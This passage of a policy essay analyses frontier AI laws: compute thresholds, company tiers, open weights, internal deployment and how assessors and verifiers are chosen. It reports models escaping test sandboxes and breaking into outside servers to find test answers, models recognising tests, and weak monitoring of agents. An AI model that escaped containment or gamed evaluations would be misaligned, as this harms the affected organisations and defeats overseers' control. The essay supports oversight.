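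A legislature also has to decide when coverage begins. California's frontier law, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough computing to cross the line. The FRONTIER Act also covers a company that has "initiated" training but leaves out the words about intention, so a company could argue that it is not a frontier developer until the count passes 10^26. The European rule is clearer. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting a model to cross the EU line, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that this can happen while the developer is still planning the run. Plover would cross that line after about 4.2 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the way through its data, and its developer would know that in advance.

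Training computation is harder to count when two companies train the same model. Suppose Plover's laboratory stops training at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a start-up downloads them and trains the model further, adding 5% to the total. The FRONTIER Act counts "the original training run" together with whatever "the developer" does to an earlier model. This could make the start-up a frontier developer because of computing that another company paid for. It could also mean that neither company is a frontier developer, although the finished model has used more than 10^26 operations.

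According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission's guidelines normally make the second company responsible as a provider (roughly the Act's word for a developer) if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this version of Plover, that would be 3.2 × 10^25 operations. A company that can't know or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. A start-up modifying a model whose maker publishes no figures could therefore become a provider with about a tenth of the compute it would take with Plover.

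### Adding the size of the company

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and how much their developers have to do depends on their revenue and AI spending. Any company that trains a covered model is a frontier developer, whatever its size. It is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it both had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it both had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Revenue and spending are measured again on the first day of every month.

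| Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer only |
| $60 million | $3 billion | Large |
| $4 billion | $12 billion | Large |
| $6 billion | $14 billion (Heron's developer) | Very large |

Suppose Plover's laboratory is the one with $30 million in revenue. It has spent three times the amount required for the large tier but has sold very little. It must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and obey any emergency order. It does not have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, hire an annual auditor, or regularly send officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. It does not need a licensed verifier either. Its release report could also be thin, because the only risk assessments the bill requires in it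 are those the developer carried out under its safety framework, and this laboratory does not have to have a framework.

If the laboratory sold another $21 million of subscriptions, it would move up a tier even if Plover stayed the same. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who otherwise supports the bill, points out a similar gap in the highest tier. A research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue, so King would let either revenue or spending put a company in that tier.

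A laboratory's spending is a better guide than its revenue to what it may be building. Revenue roughly indicates how many people use a company's products and whether it can afford lawyers and auditors, but a laboratory that can spend $3 billion on chips and researchers can afford an audit even if it has little revenue.

Other drafts and laws have larger gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the bill, included a revenue threshold in its basic definition of a frontier developer. A laboratory with too little revenue would have been exempt from even the lightest duties. California counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, however much it spends.

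The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' money to the developer's own, so that a rich parent company cannot avoid the upper tiers by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. However, the text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns the laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting error, but a company with billions at stake would have good reason to argue for the literal reading in court.

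### A threshold that can only go up

The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and set them at the level that best captures dangerous models, accounting for advances in efficiency. That requirement conflicts with the ban on lowering thresholds, because greater efficiency is mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold.

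Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. A model as capable as Plover, which took 1.06 × 10^26 operations in 2026, would take 2.6 × 10^25 in 2028 and 1.3 × 10^25 in 2029. The later models would be just as dangerous, but the bill would not cover them. The halving is an assumption, but some capable models are already far below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that competed with leading American ones when it appeared in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

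One reason to let officials raise the threshold is that chips get cheaper, so an exceptional training run becomes an ordinary one, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover companies well behind the frontier. Allowing only increases also prevents officials from extending the law to companies that Congress chose to leave out. But the same threshold is meant to identify both the most capable models of the day and the dangerous ones. It has to rise to keep up with the frontier, but fall to keep covering dangerous models as dangerous abilities become cheaper to produce.

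King would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold, and would also let a model qualify by scoring high enough on benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. Congress could limit the power to lower the threshold by requiring published evidence. It could also apply to decreases the 180-day delay that the bill already sets for increases.

In Europe, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to spare local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a way to rebut the presumption, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold "outdated", according to Euronews (2025). The Commission can revise the threshold or add benchmarks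 without new legislation, the law firm Freshfields explains. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

### Open-weight models

Open weights have advantages for security. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers to look for flaws in its network, without sending a map of that network to another company. Outside researchers can study the weights directly. People who run downloaded weights also do not depend on one supplier, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026 when they lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 overnight. Open weights help competition as well, because a small company can build on an open model without paying a larger rival for every query or fearing that the rival will cut it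 off.

The same independence helps attackers, because nobody can recall their copies. The balance of benefit and risk probably depends on the model. Publishing one only slightly better than those already available adds little danger, but publishing the first model that can reliably hack into power stations would give attackers a tool before defenders had fixed many of the vulnerabilities.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act makes no exception for open weights. It counts publishing the weights as deployment, and a company that first sells access to a model and later publishes its weights may have to do a new risk assessment and publish a new report.

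That report can come out on the same day as the weights, which is a weakness. A critic who reads the report and spots a serious flaw can still persuade the company or the government to act if the model is hosted, but it is too late once the weights are public. A drafter could require the report, say, 60 days before the developer publishes the weights, without changing the rule for hosted models.

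The bill is also unclear about whether developers can defend a model by arguing that similar ones are already available. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". So a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's open model gives the same one. Yet the weapons clause in the same definition applies only to assistance that "is not publicly available", and help from a model that anyone can download may well be public. A court could read the two provisions either way. Congress should choose between them, because the first reading makes developers responsible for the full capability of every new open model, while the second loosens regulation each time someone releases a dangerous model.

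### Foreign developers

The FRONTIER Act applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A Chinese company that sells subscriptions to Americans would very likely qualify, but it is less clear whether posting model weights online for anyone to download is enough. A developer with no staff or property in the United States could also ignore a fine of $1 million a day more easily than OpenAI could.

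The EU also wants to supervise foreign developers and faces the same difficulty. Its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was hiring 38 more people in July 2026 to monitor companies including OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, Fortune (2026) reported. By September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex (2026). But Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex that even a power to restrict a model might not matter if the model remained available online.

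Domestic developers can fairly complain if they bear costs that foreign competitors avoid. Exempting them would be a poor answer, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its developer is American. A government can also assess foreign open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, because its testers can download them. King notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, already develops methods for comparing American and foreign models. A government can use the results of such tests to warn hospitals and power companies about the capabilities attackers now have, even when it can't order the developer to do anything.

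### Models trained on other models' answers

Distillation weakens a compute threshold further. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens of Plover's output takes about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/250 of the US threshold. The smaller model may come close to Plover in a narrow field such as finding software flaws, though it will not match Plover at everything.

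Under the Commission's guidelines, the rules for general-purpose models also cover smaller variants of a large model, according to Technology's Legal Edge, though that does not by itself make the variants systemic-risk models. The FRONTIER Act mentions distilled models only in its section on emergency orders. An order against Plover would also apply to later models trained "in substantial part" on its outputs. It would not cover a distilled copy made before the order. Nor would it cover a later copy made by someone unconnected to the developer, because the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

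A drafter could add the first model's training compute to the second's. Plover's small successor would then start at 1.06 × 10^26 operations. But developers routinely use text from large models to train small ones, so this rule could cover hundreds of harmless products. The combined total would work better as a reason to require testing, with full duties only if the tests show that the distilled model has kept a dangerous ability. A trigger based on capability therefore seems hard to avoid, at least for distilled models.

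### Models used only inside the company

A company usually has its most capable model before the public does. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model had broken out of a sealed test environment. The models used previously unknown software flaws they had found, along with stolen passwords, to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the models were looking for the answers to a security test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A law that covered models only once they were released would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model.

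The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal models. Every three months, a large developer must normally send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. A very large developer's verifier must also examine internal use. An emergency order can stop internal use or even development.

Most of these provisions apply only to the upper tiers. The laboratory with $3 billion in spending and $30 million in revenue could use Plover only internally, to write code and design its successor, without publishing a report, because that duty starts with deployment. It would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, so the government might first hear of Plover after something had gone wrong. A research laboratory with no product is the kind of company most likely to be in this position, so it would make sense to apply the duties on internal use to every frontier developer.

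### The EU research exemption

The EU AI Act does not mention internal use as plainly, and it has two exemptions for research, quoted here from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a copy of the Act marked with proposed changes. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

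These exemptions are understandable, since a university should not need a compliance department for each experiment, and companies have to test dangerous models for anyone to learn what they can do. Legislators were probably thinking of research that stays in the laboratory.

Seven months before the Hugging Face attack, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argued that the exemptions are narrower than they look. The Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, and Apollo, which tests models for deception, thinks this can include supplying a system for the company's own use. The Act can also apply when staff in the EU use a system or when its output is used there.

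The main difficulty with this argument is that the Act uses "putting into service" for *systems* but "placing on the market" for general-purpose *models*. A company could argue that a model it keeps in-house is never placed on the market. Apollo replies that companies normally build their internal models into systems, with tools and permissions, and that Recital 97, an explanatory passage of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once this happens. Article 2(6) requires scientific research to be the only purpose, and a model that helps engineers build a future commercial product would also have a commercial purpose.

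Apollo's reading is persuasive for a model that employees use every day, but less persuasive for the events of July, when the models were undergoing a security test, which Article 2(8) appears to protect. The exception for real-world testing does not fit well either, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to leave the test environment. If OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 Sol on the European market before the test, Article 2(8) would protect it less than the unreleased model tested with it. Apollo's routes also require some link with the EU, and it is doubtful that breaking into a European server counts as the "use" of a model's output there.

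Some lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act could not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act needs updating if the exemption really is that broad. In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its questions, according to *EU 'currently assessing'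 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Whichever side is right, a company that believes the exemption protects its tests has little legal reason to tell Brussels about them, or about an escape. Brando Benifei, another member of the Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported.

A legislature writing a new law can keep the exemption for ordinary research but deny it to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would leave most academic work exempt, because few universities train models that large. From the start of training, the law could require developers of larger models to contain them and report any escape. It could require public documentation only at release. Companies could still run dangerous tests, but they would have to report an escape even if it happened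 during internal research.

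## Deciding who carries out the assessment

Someone has to examine each model that a law covers. That can be the developer, a technical institute inside government, an intelligence or cybersecurity agency, a regulator, or a private verifier. Each option has a serious weakness, so most regimes combine two or three.

| Assessor | Expertise | Independence from the developer | Access to secrets | Speed | Accountability |
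|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on its own models | None | Complete | Immediate | Courts, if it lies or breaks a duty |
| Technical institute | High, across many companies' models | Good, but it may need the developer's goodwill | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Fast once access is agreed | Ministers and parliament |
| Intelligence agency | High on hacking, uneven elsewhere | Good | Built for classified work | Fast, if it has staff to spare | Mostly behind closed doors |
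| Regulator | Depends on whom it can hire | Good, though companies lobby it | Legal power to demand it | Slow, because companies have procedural rights | Courts and parliament |
| Private verifier | Potentially high | Weak if the developer hires it | By law, if the statute grants it | Fast once engaged | Loss of licence |

Every regime relies on the developer to some extent. Its engineers built the model, hold the records and can test a new version as soon as it exists. The developer of Heron, the invented model that shuts down a power grid, could run the attack hundreds of times before an outsider had signed a confidentiality agreement. But a safety team that finds a flaw a week before launch has to ask colleagues to give up revenue, and the executive who decides may also be responsible for the launch. The developer's own tests are a sensible starting point, but if a law requires nothing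 more, the people who report the results will be those with the most to lose from a bad one.

### Technical institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain has the best-known public assessor, the AI Security Institute, which describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT states in its annual report for 2025–26 that the institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million ($161 million) for the institute and £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

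Money affects the findings as well as the number of models an institute can test. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning in July that cheap tests can understate how good a model is at hacking, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Suppose Heron brings down the replica grid in one attempt out of 200 on average. An assessor who can afford only 50 attempts has a 78% chance of seeing no successful attack (0.995^50), and might then honestly report that Heron seems safe. For an assessor who can afford 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing no successful attack is less than 1%.

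An institute that works through agreements also has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If the institute could block releases, developers might share less with it voluntarily, so Parliament would have to give it a legal right of access at the same time.

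The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

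CAISI's future is less secure than the British institute's. The draft Great American AI Act would have formally established it within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029, King writes. The July FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. King still wants Congress to invest heavily in it, so that it can supply testing methods that government and industry both respect while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. This division would also let CAISI stay on better terms with the companies, because it would not be punishing them.

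### The NSA and the Federation of American Scientists' objection

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA the leading role. The agency's staff break into computers as part of their work, so they should recognise a model that is good at it, and they already have secure places to work. The government classifies the agency's budget and headcount, so outsiders can't tell how many people it could spare to test models.

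The NSA could also use some of the flaws it would be looking for. It found a flaw in Windows and used it in secret until someone stole its hacking tool and published it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack exploited the same flaw and disrupted British hospitals. An agency that collects such tools might prefer to study a dangerous model quietly, even when hospitals would be better off with a warning.

Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA helps write the classified benchmark, and its director then decides which models meet it. Liu argues that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. Designating a harmless model delays its developer and wastes officials' time, while missing a dangerous one means it is released without the necessary safeguards. Developers also have less reason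 to volunteer when they can't see the test or check that officials apply it evenly.

The NSA writes the benchmark with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. The director must consult other officials before designating a model, but does not need their agreement.

Liu would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are private non-profit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for one government sponsor. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers could not become important customers. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) sets out the procedure:

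1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns the work to a centre. The developer gives the centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
4. The centre sends its sponsor a classified report stating, for each standard, whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined.
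5. The NSA director makes the final decision after considering the report.

Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million for each later year, or $110–275 million over five years. These figures are starting points, and Liu wants the Defense Department and the centres to prepare a formal estimate. Liu's fallback is a smaller one-year pilot.

Liu's proposal is modelled partly on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP is a good precedent for separating testing from the decision, but a weaker one for independence, because cloud companies hire and pay their own assessors. Liu's proposal improves on this by using centres that the government already funds.

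The centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers. All four are sponsored by agencies responsible for carrying out the order, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would assign the work. The director could also overrule a centre in secret. Congress could make that harder by requiring the director to send written reasons to the intelligence committees whenever a decision departs from a centre's findings.

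Liu also wants NIST to invite public comments and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early. The cautionary example is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The federal cybersecurity agency set it up in 2021 without clear published criteria for membership, and its first members were mostly the largest cloud and security companies. The agency's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join.

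The plan covers hacking, since that is what the order's benchmark measures. A law that also covered biological weapons would need assessors with biology laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a similar federally funded centre at the Commerce Department, which could be better suited to a wider programme.

### Regulators as assessors

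A regulator can demand information and access to models that an institute would have to request. The EU AI Office can require developers to hand over information, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A company that objects can go to court, a check that the NSA's secret process lacks.

A regulator has a harder time finding people who can do the work. The AI Office was seeking 38 recruits in July 2026, but the companies it supervises can pay engineers far more than the Commission can. Companies may also be less frank with an office that can fine them. A regulator short of staff could have an institute or outside experts run the tests while it makes the legal decisions itself.

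### The case for private verifiers

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act hope that private bodies can attract people governments can't. King expects former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from safety institutes to set up licensed verifiers. The idea goes back at least to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them.

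Like a published-framework law, this arrangement keeps test methods out of the statute. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, praises it for combining one public standard with competing verifiers whose licences the government can revoke. King reports that the legal scholar Charlie Bullock, who had criticised the earlier draft, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

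### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant must then submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will prescribe fixes and check that developers make them. The applicant must also include its staff's qualifications and name any subcontractors in the plan. For example, a verifier could hire biologists to test a model's knowledge of pathogens, but would remain responsible for their work.

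The applicant also has to prove that it is independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves most of the details to the Under Secretary, whose rules must require verifiers to report their sources of funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

The Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that the applicant has demonstrated its independence and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses meet the bill's standard. That standard weighs benefits against catastrophic risk. No set of tests can guarantee that a model meets it, so the Under Secretary will have to decide how much confidence is enough. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on granting and revoking licences.

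The Under Secretary must revoke a licence in any of these circumstances:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its obligations under the bill's section on verification.
- A model that it verified fails to meet the risk standard.

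A verifier can keep its licence after a model fails if the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the model failed because the developer did not make that fix. This rule gives verifiers a reason to put warnings in writing. It could also lead them to recommend 80 fixes when only five matter, so that they have a defence whatever goes wrong.

The Under Secretary would therefore have great influence over who may assess the industry. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, unlike every other under secretary in the department. The post suggests that this is left over from the earlier draft, which gave similar duties to a CAISI director appointed by the Secretary. Requiring confirmation would give Congress a say before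 someone takes control of the licences.

### What a licensed verifier would do

Each very large developer must retain a verifier for continuous assessment. At least every six months, the verifier must send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a response that includes the verifier's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

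If the verifier concludes between reports that new information has overturned an earlier favourable finding, it has seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a result or check a fix.

If a verifier determines that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order. The verifier must do this as soon as practicable and within 72 hours at most, but the clock starts only when it makes its determination. A verifier worried about losing a client could prolong its analysis of Heron's attack on the grid for three weeks before reaching a conclusion. For critical safety incidents, a developer's 72 hours start when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Congress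 could apply the same test to verifiers.

The system could take years to start. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, and the duty to retain a verifier begins no earlier than a year after a body with capacity to take on a client is licensed. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. The licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first such licence were granted on 1 December 2027, existing very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to retain a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until June 2029.

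The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would review the market every year. It would count the licensed verifiers, assess whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new entrants, and examine how independent the verifiers were from the industry. On the schedule above, its first report would be due by March 2028, before any developer had to hire a verifier.

### The simpler compliance audit

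The bill separately requires an annual compliance audit, which has a narrower purpose than verification. King compares the audit to checking that a student's essay answers the question, and verification to judging whether the essay's arguments are sound.

| | Compliance audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
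| Who does it | A competent third party, with no licence needed | A body licensed by the Under Secretary |
| Frequency | Once a year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |

The auditor must also examine the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have enough authority to carry it out. This can reveal problems that a simple checklist would miss, such as a head of safety who had no power to delay a launch even though the company completed every promised test.

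### Who pays and who chooses

Under the July bill, a very large developer would choose its own verifier. The bill creates no public fund for assessments, so the developer would presumably pay the verifier too.

The bill bans financial ties between a developer and its auditor, and fees that depend on the result, but only for the compliance audit. It does not explicitly ban either for verifiers, although their judgments matter more. The Under Secretary could include similar bans in the conflict-of-interest rules, but Congress could simply write them into the statute.

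Even a fixed fee can influence a verifier that wants to keep its client. Suppose a verifier earns $30 million a year, $12 million of it from Heron's developer. If it gives Heron a bad report and the developer switches to another verifier, the first verifier loses 40% of its income. The developer loses much less, because the new verifier is also licensed. Only a handful of companies would need verifiers, so the first verifier would struggle to replace the client.

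An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly this arrangement can work. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 plants over two years and had independent teams repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit.

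For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other teams recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accuracy. The auditors of these plants were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one helped. AI assessments also involve more judgment than measuring smoke does, which makes them harder to recheck. But if auditors produced false readings of smoke, which is easy to measure, there is even more reason to worry about a verifier judging whether Heron's benefits outweigh its risks.

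King argues that competition will reward good verifiers, since no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true of speed and basic competence, but developers may also prefer verifiers that ask for fewer fixes, and competition would reward that too. The threat of losing a verifier's licence discourages such leniency only if officials find out that an assessment was poor.

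Other sources of pressure on verifiers are weak. The bill sets fines for developers that break the verification rules but none for verifiers. It also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If Heron caused $2 billion of damage without injuring anyone, the verifier could not be sued, even if it had lied. Some protection makes sense because a small organisation could not insure itself against a disaster of that size. Congress could instead cap the verifier's liability, or remove the protection for a verifier that knowingly misreported its findings.

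A verifier's employees could also tell officials about a softened report, but the bill has no channel for whistleblowers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complained. The bill lets members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but a manager's deletion of a bad finding would not necessarily count as one.

### Assignment, levies and rotation

The most direct remedy is for the government to assign verifiers instead of letting developers choose their own. A verifier would then have less reason to please a developer, since a lenient report would not win it the next contract.

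Letting officials assign verifiers creates a different risk, because they could send the harshest verifier to a company they dislike and the most lenient to an ally. After the administration's dispute with Anthropic, developers would have good reason to worry about this. A lottery among qualified verifiers would protect developers better than leaving the choice to an official. The statute would still have to exclude verifiers with conflicts of interest, and the lottery would offer little protection if only two verifiers had licences.

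Under a levy, the government would collect money from developers and pay the verifiers itself, so a developer could not influence a verifier by threatening to withhold a fee or by offering more work. The July bill already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend that system. A levy of 0.1% of AI spending would raise $14 million over three years from Heron's developer, which spent $14 billion in that time. Basing the levy on spending instead of revenue would also make a rich laboratory with few customers pay its share. A levy does little good if the developer still chooses who receives the money.

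Rotation limits how long a verifier and a developer work together, and so how comfortable they become with each other. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the lead partner on a public company's audit to change every five years, though the company could keep the same audit firm. Five years is a long time in AI, but if verifiers changed every six months, each would leave just as it had learned how the developer worked. A two-year term would allow at least four regular reports. The old and new verifiers could work on the last one together, which would give the new verifier time to learn and a chance to spot what the old one had missed.

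Rechecking may be the easiest remedy to add. The July bill already lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce earlier findings, but it does not require a different verifier to do this. Congress could require a different verifier, and have CAISI or a federally funded centre repeat a random sample of the tests each year. If verifiers did not know which tests would be repeated, they would have a reason to do all of them properly.

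## Giving assessors access while protecting secrets

An assessor that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for information. If Heron's developer shows a verifier only the chatbot that customers use, the verifier may never learn that the company's engineers saw the model shut down a simulated grid six weeks earlier. But anyone who learns how Heron works could leak it. A statute therefore has to specify what assessors may see and what they may do with that information.

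### Levels of access

| Access to | What an assessor can find out about Heron | What the assessor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Whether a customer can get it to attack a grid | Whether a refusal means that it can't do something or only that it won't |
| A version without safeguards | How good it is at attacking grids | How often the safeguards would stop a real attacker |
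| Its reasoning and training records | Whether it recognised the replica grid as a test, and whether it had trained on similar ones | What influenced it without appearing in the records |
| The weights | What an attacker could add or remove by training a stolen copy | How the company uses Heron |
| Company documents and staff | What the company knew, and whether it followed its own rules | Whether the company's beliefs about Heron are correct |

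Testing a model without its safeguards shows what would happen if someone got around them, but such tests are also the most dangerous to run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins that occurred during hacking tests, three that the company disclosed in July and one that it found later. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. A law that entitles assessors to test models without safeguards should also require them to keep the tests from affecting outside systems.

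A model's reasoning is the text it writes while working through a problem. Most companies show customers only part of this text or a summary. It can reveal that a model behaved well because it treated the situation as a possible test. Records of what a model did are also useful to assessors, and preparing them for an outsider can lead a company to check its own work more carefully. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth break-in, which the company found only after assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

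Assessors seldom need their own copy of a model's weights, although S. 2938 would let the government demand one. A developer can run the assessor's training experiments on its own servers and return the results. Assessors can then answer most of the same questions without creating another copy that could be stolen.

An assessor may get access to a company's models without getting access to its internal data, or the reverse. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. In its longest study of Anthropic, later that year, METR saw a great deal of company data but did not run the unreleased models. Other assessments test the systems that monitor a company's own AI agents. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking these systems. Both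 found new vulnerabilities.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's private evidence

METR reviewed Anthropic twice in the autumn of 2026, on very different terms. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's August account of the danger that its models might pursue aims nobody intended. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions.

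The reviewers agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version of the report also contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The quality of monitoring matters more as models improve, because limited capabilities will no longer keep the risk low and safety will depend more on it.

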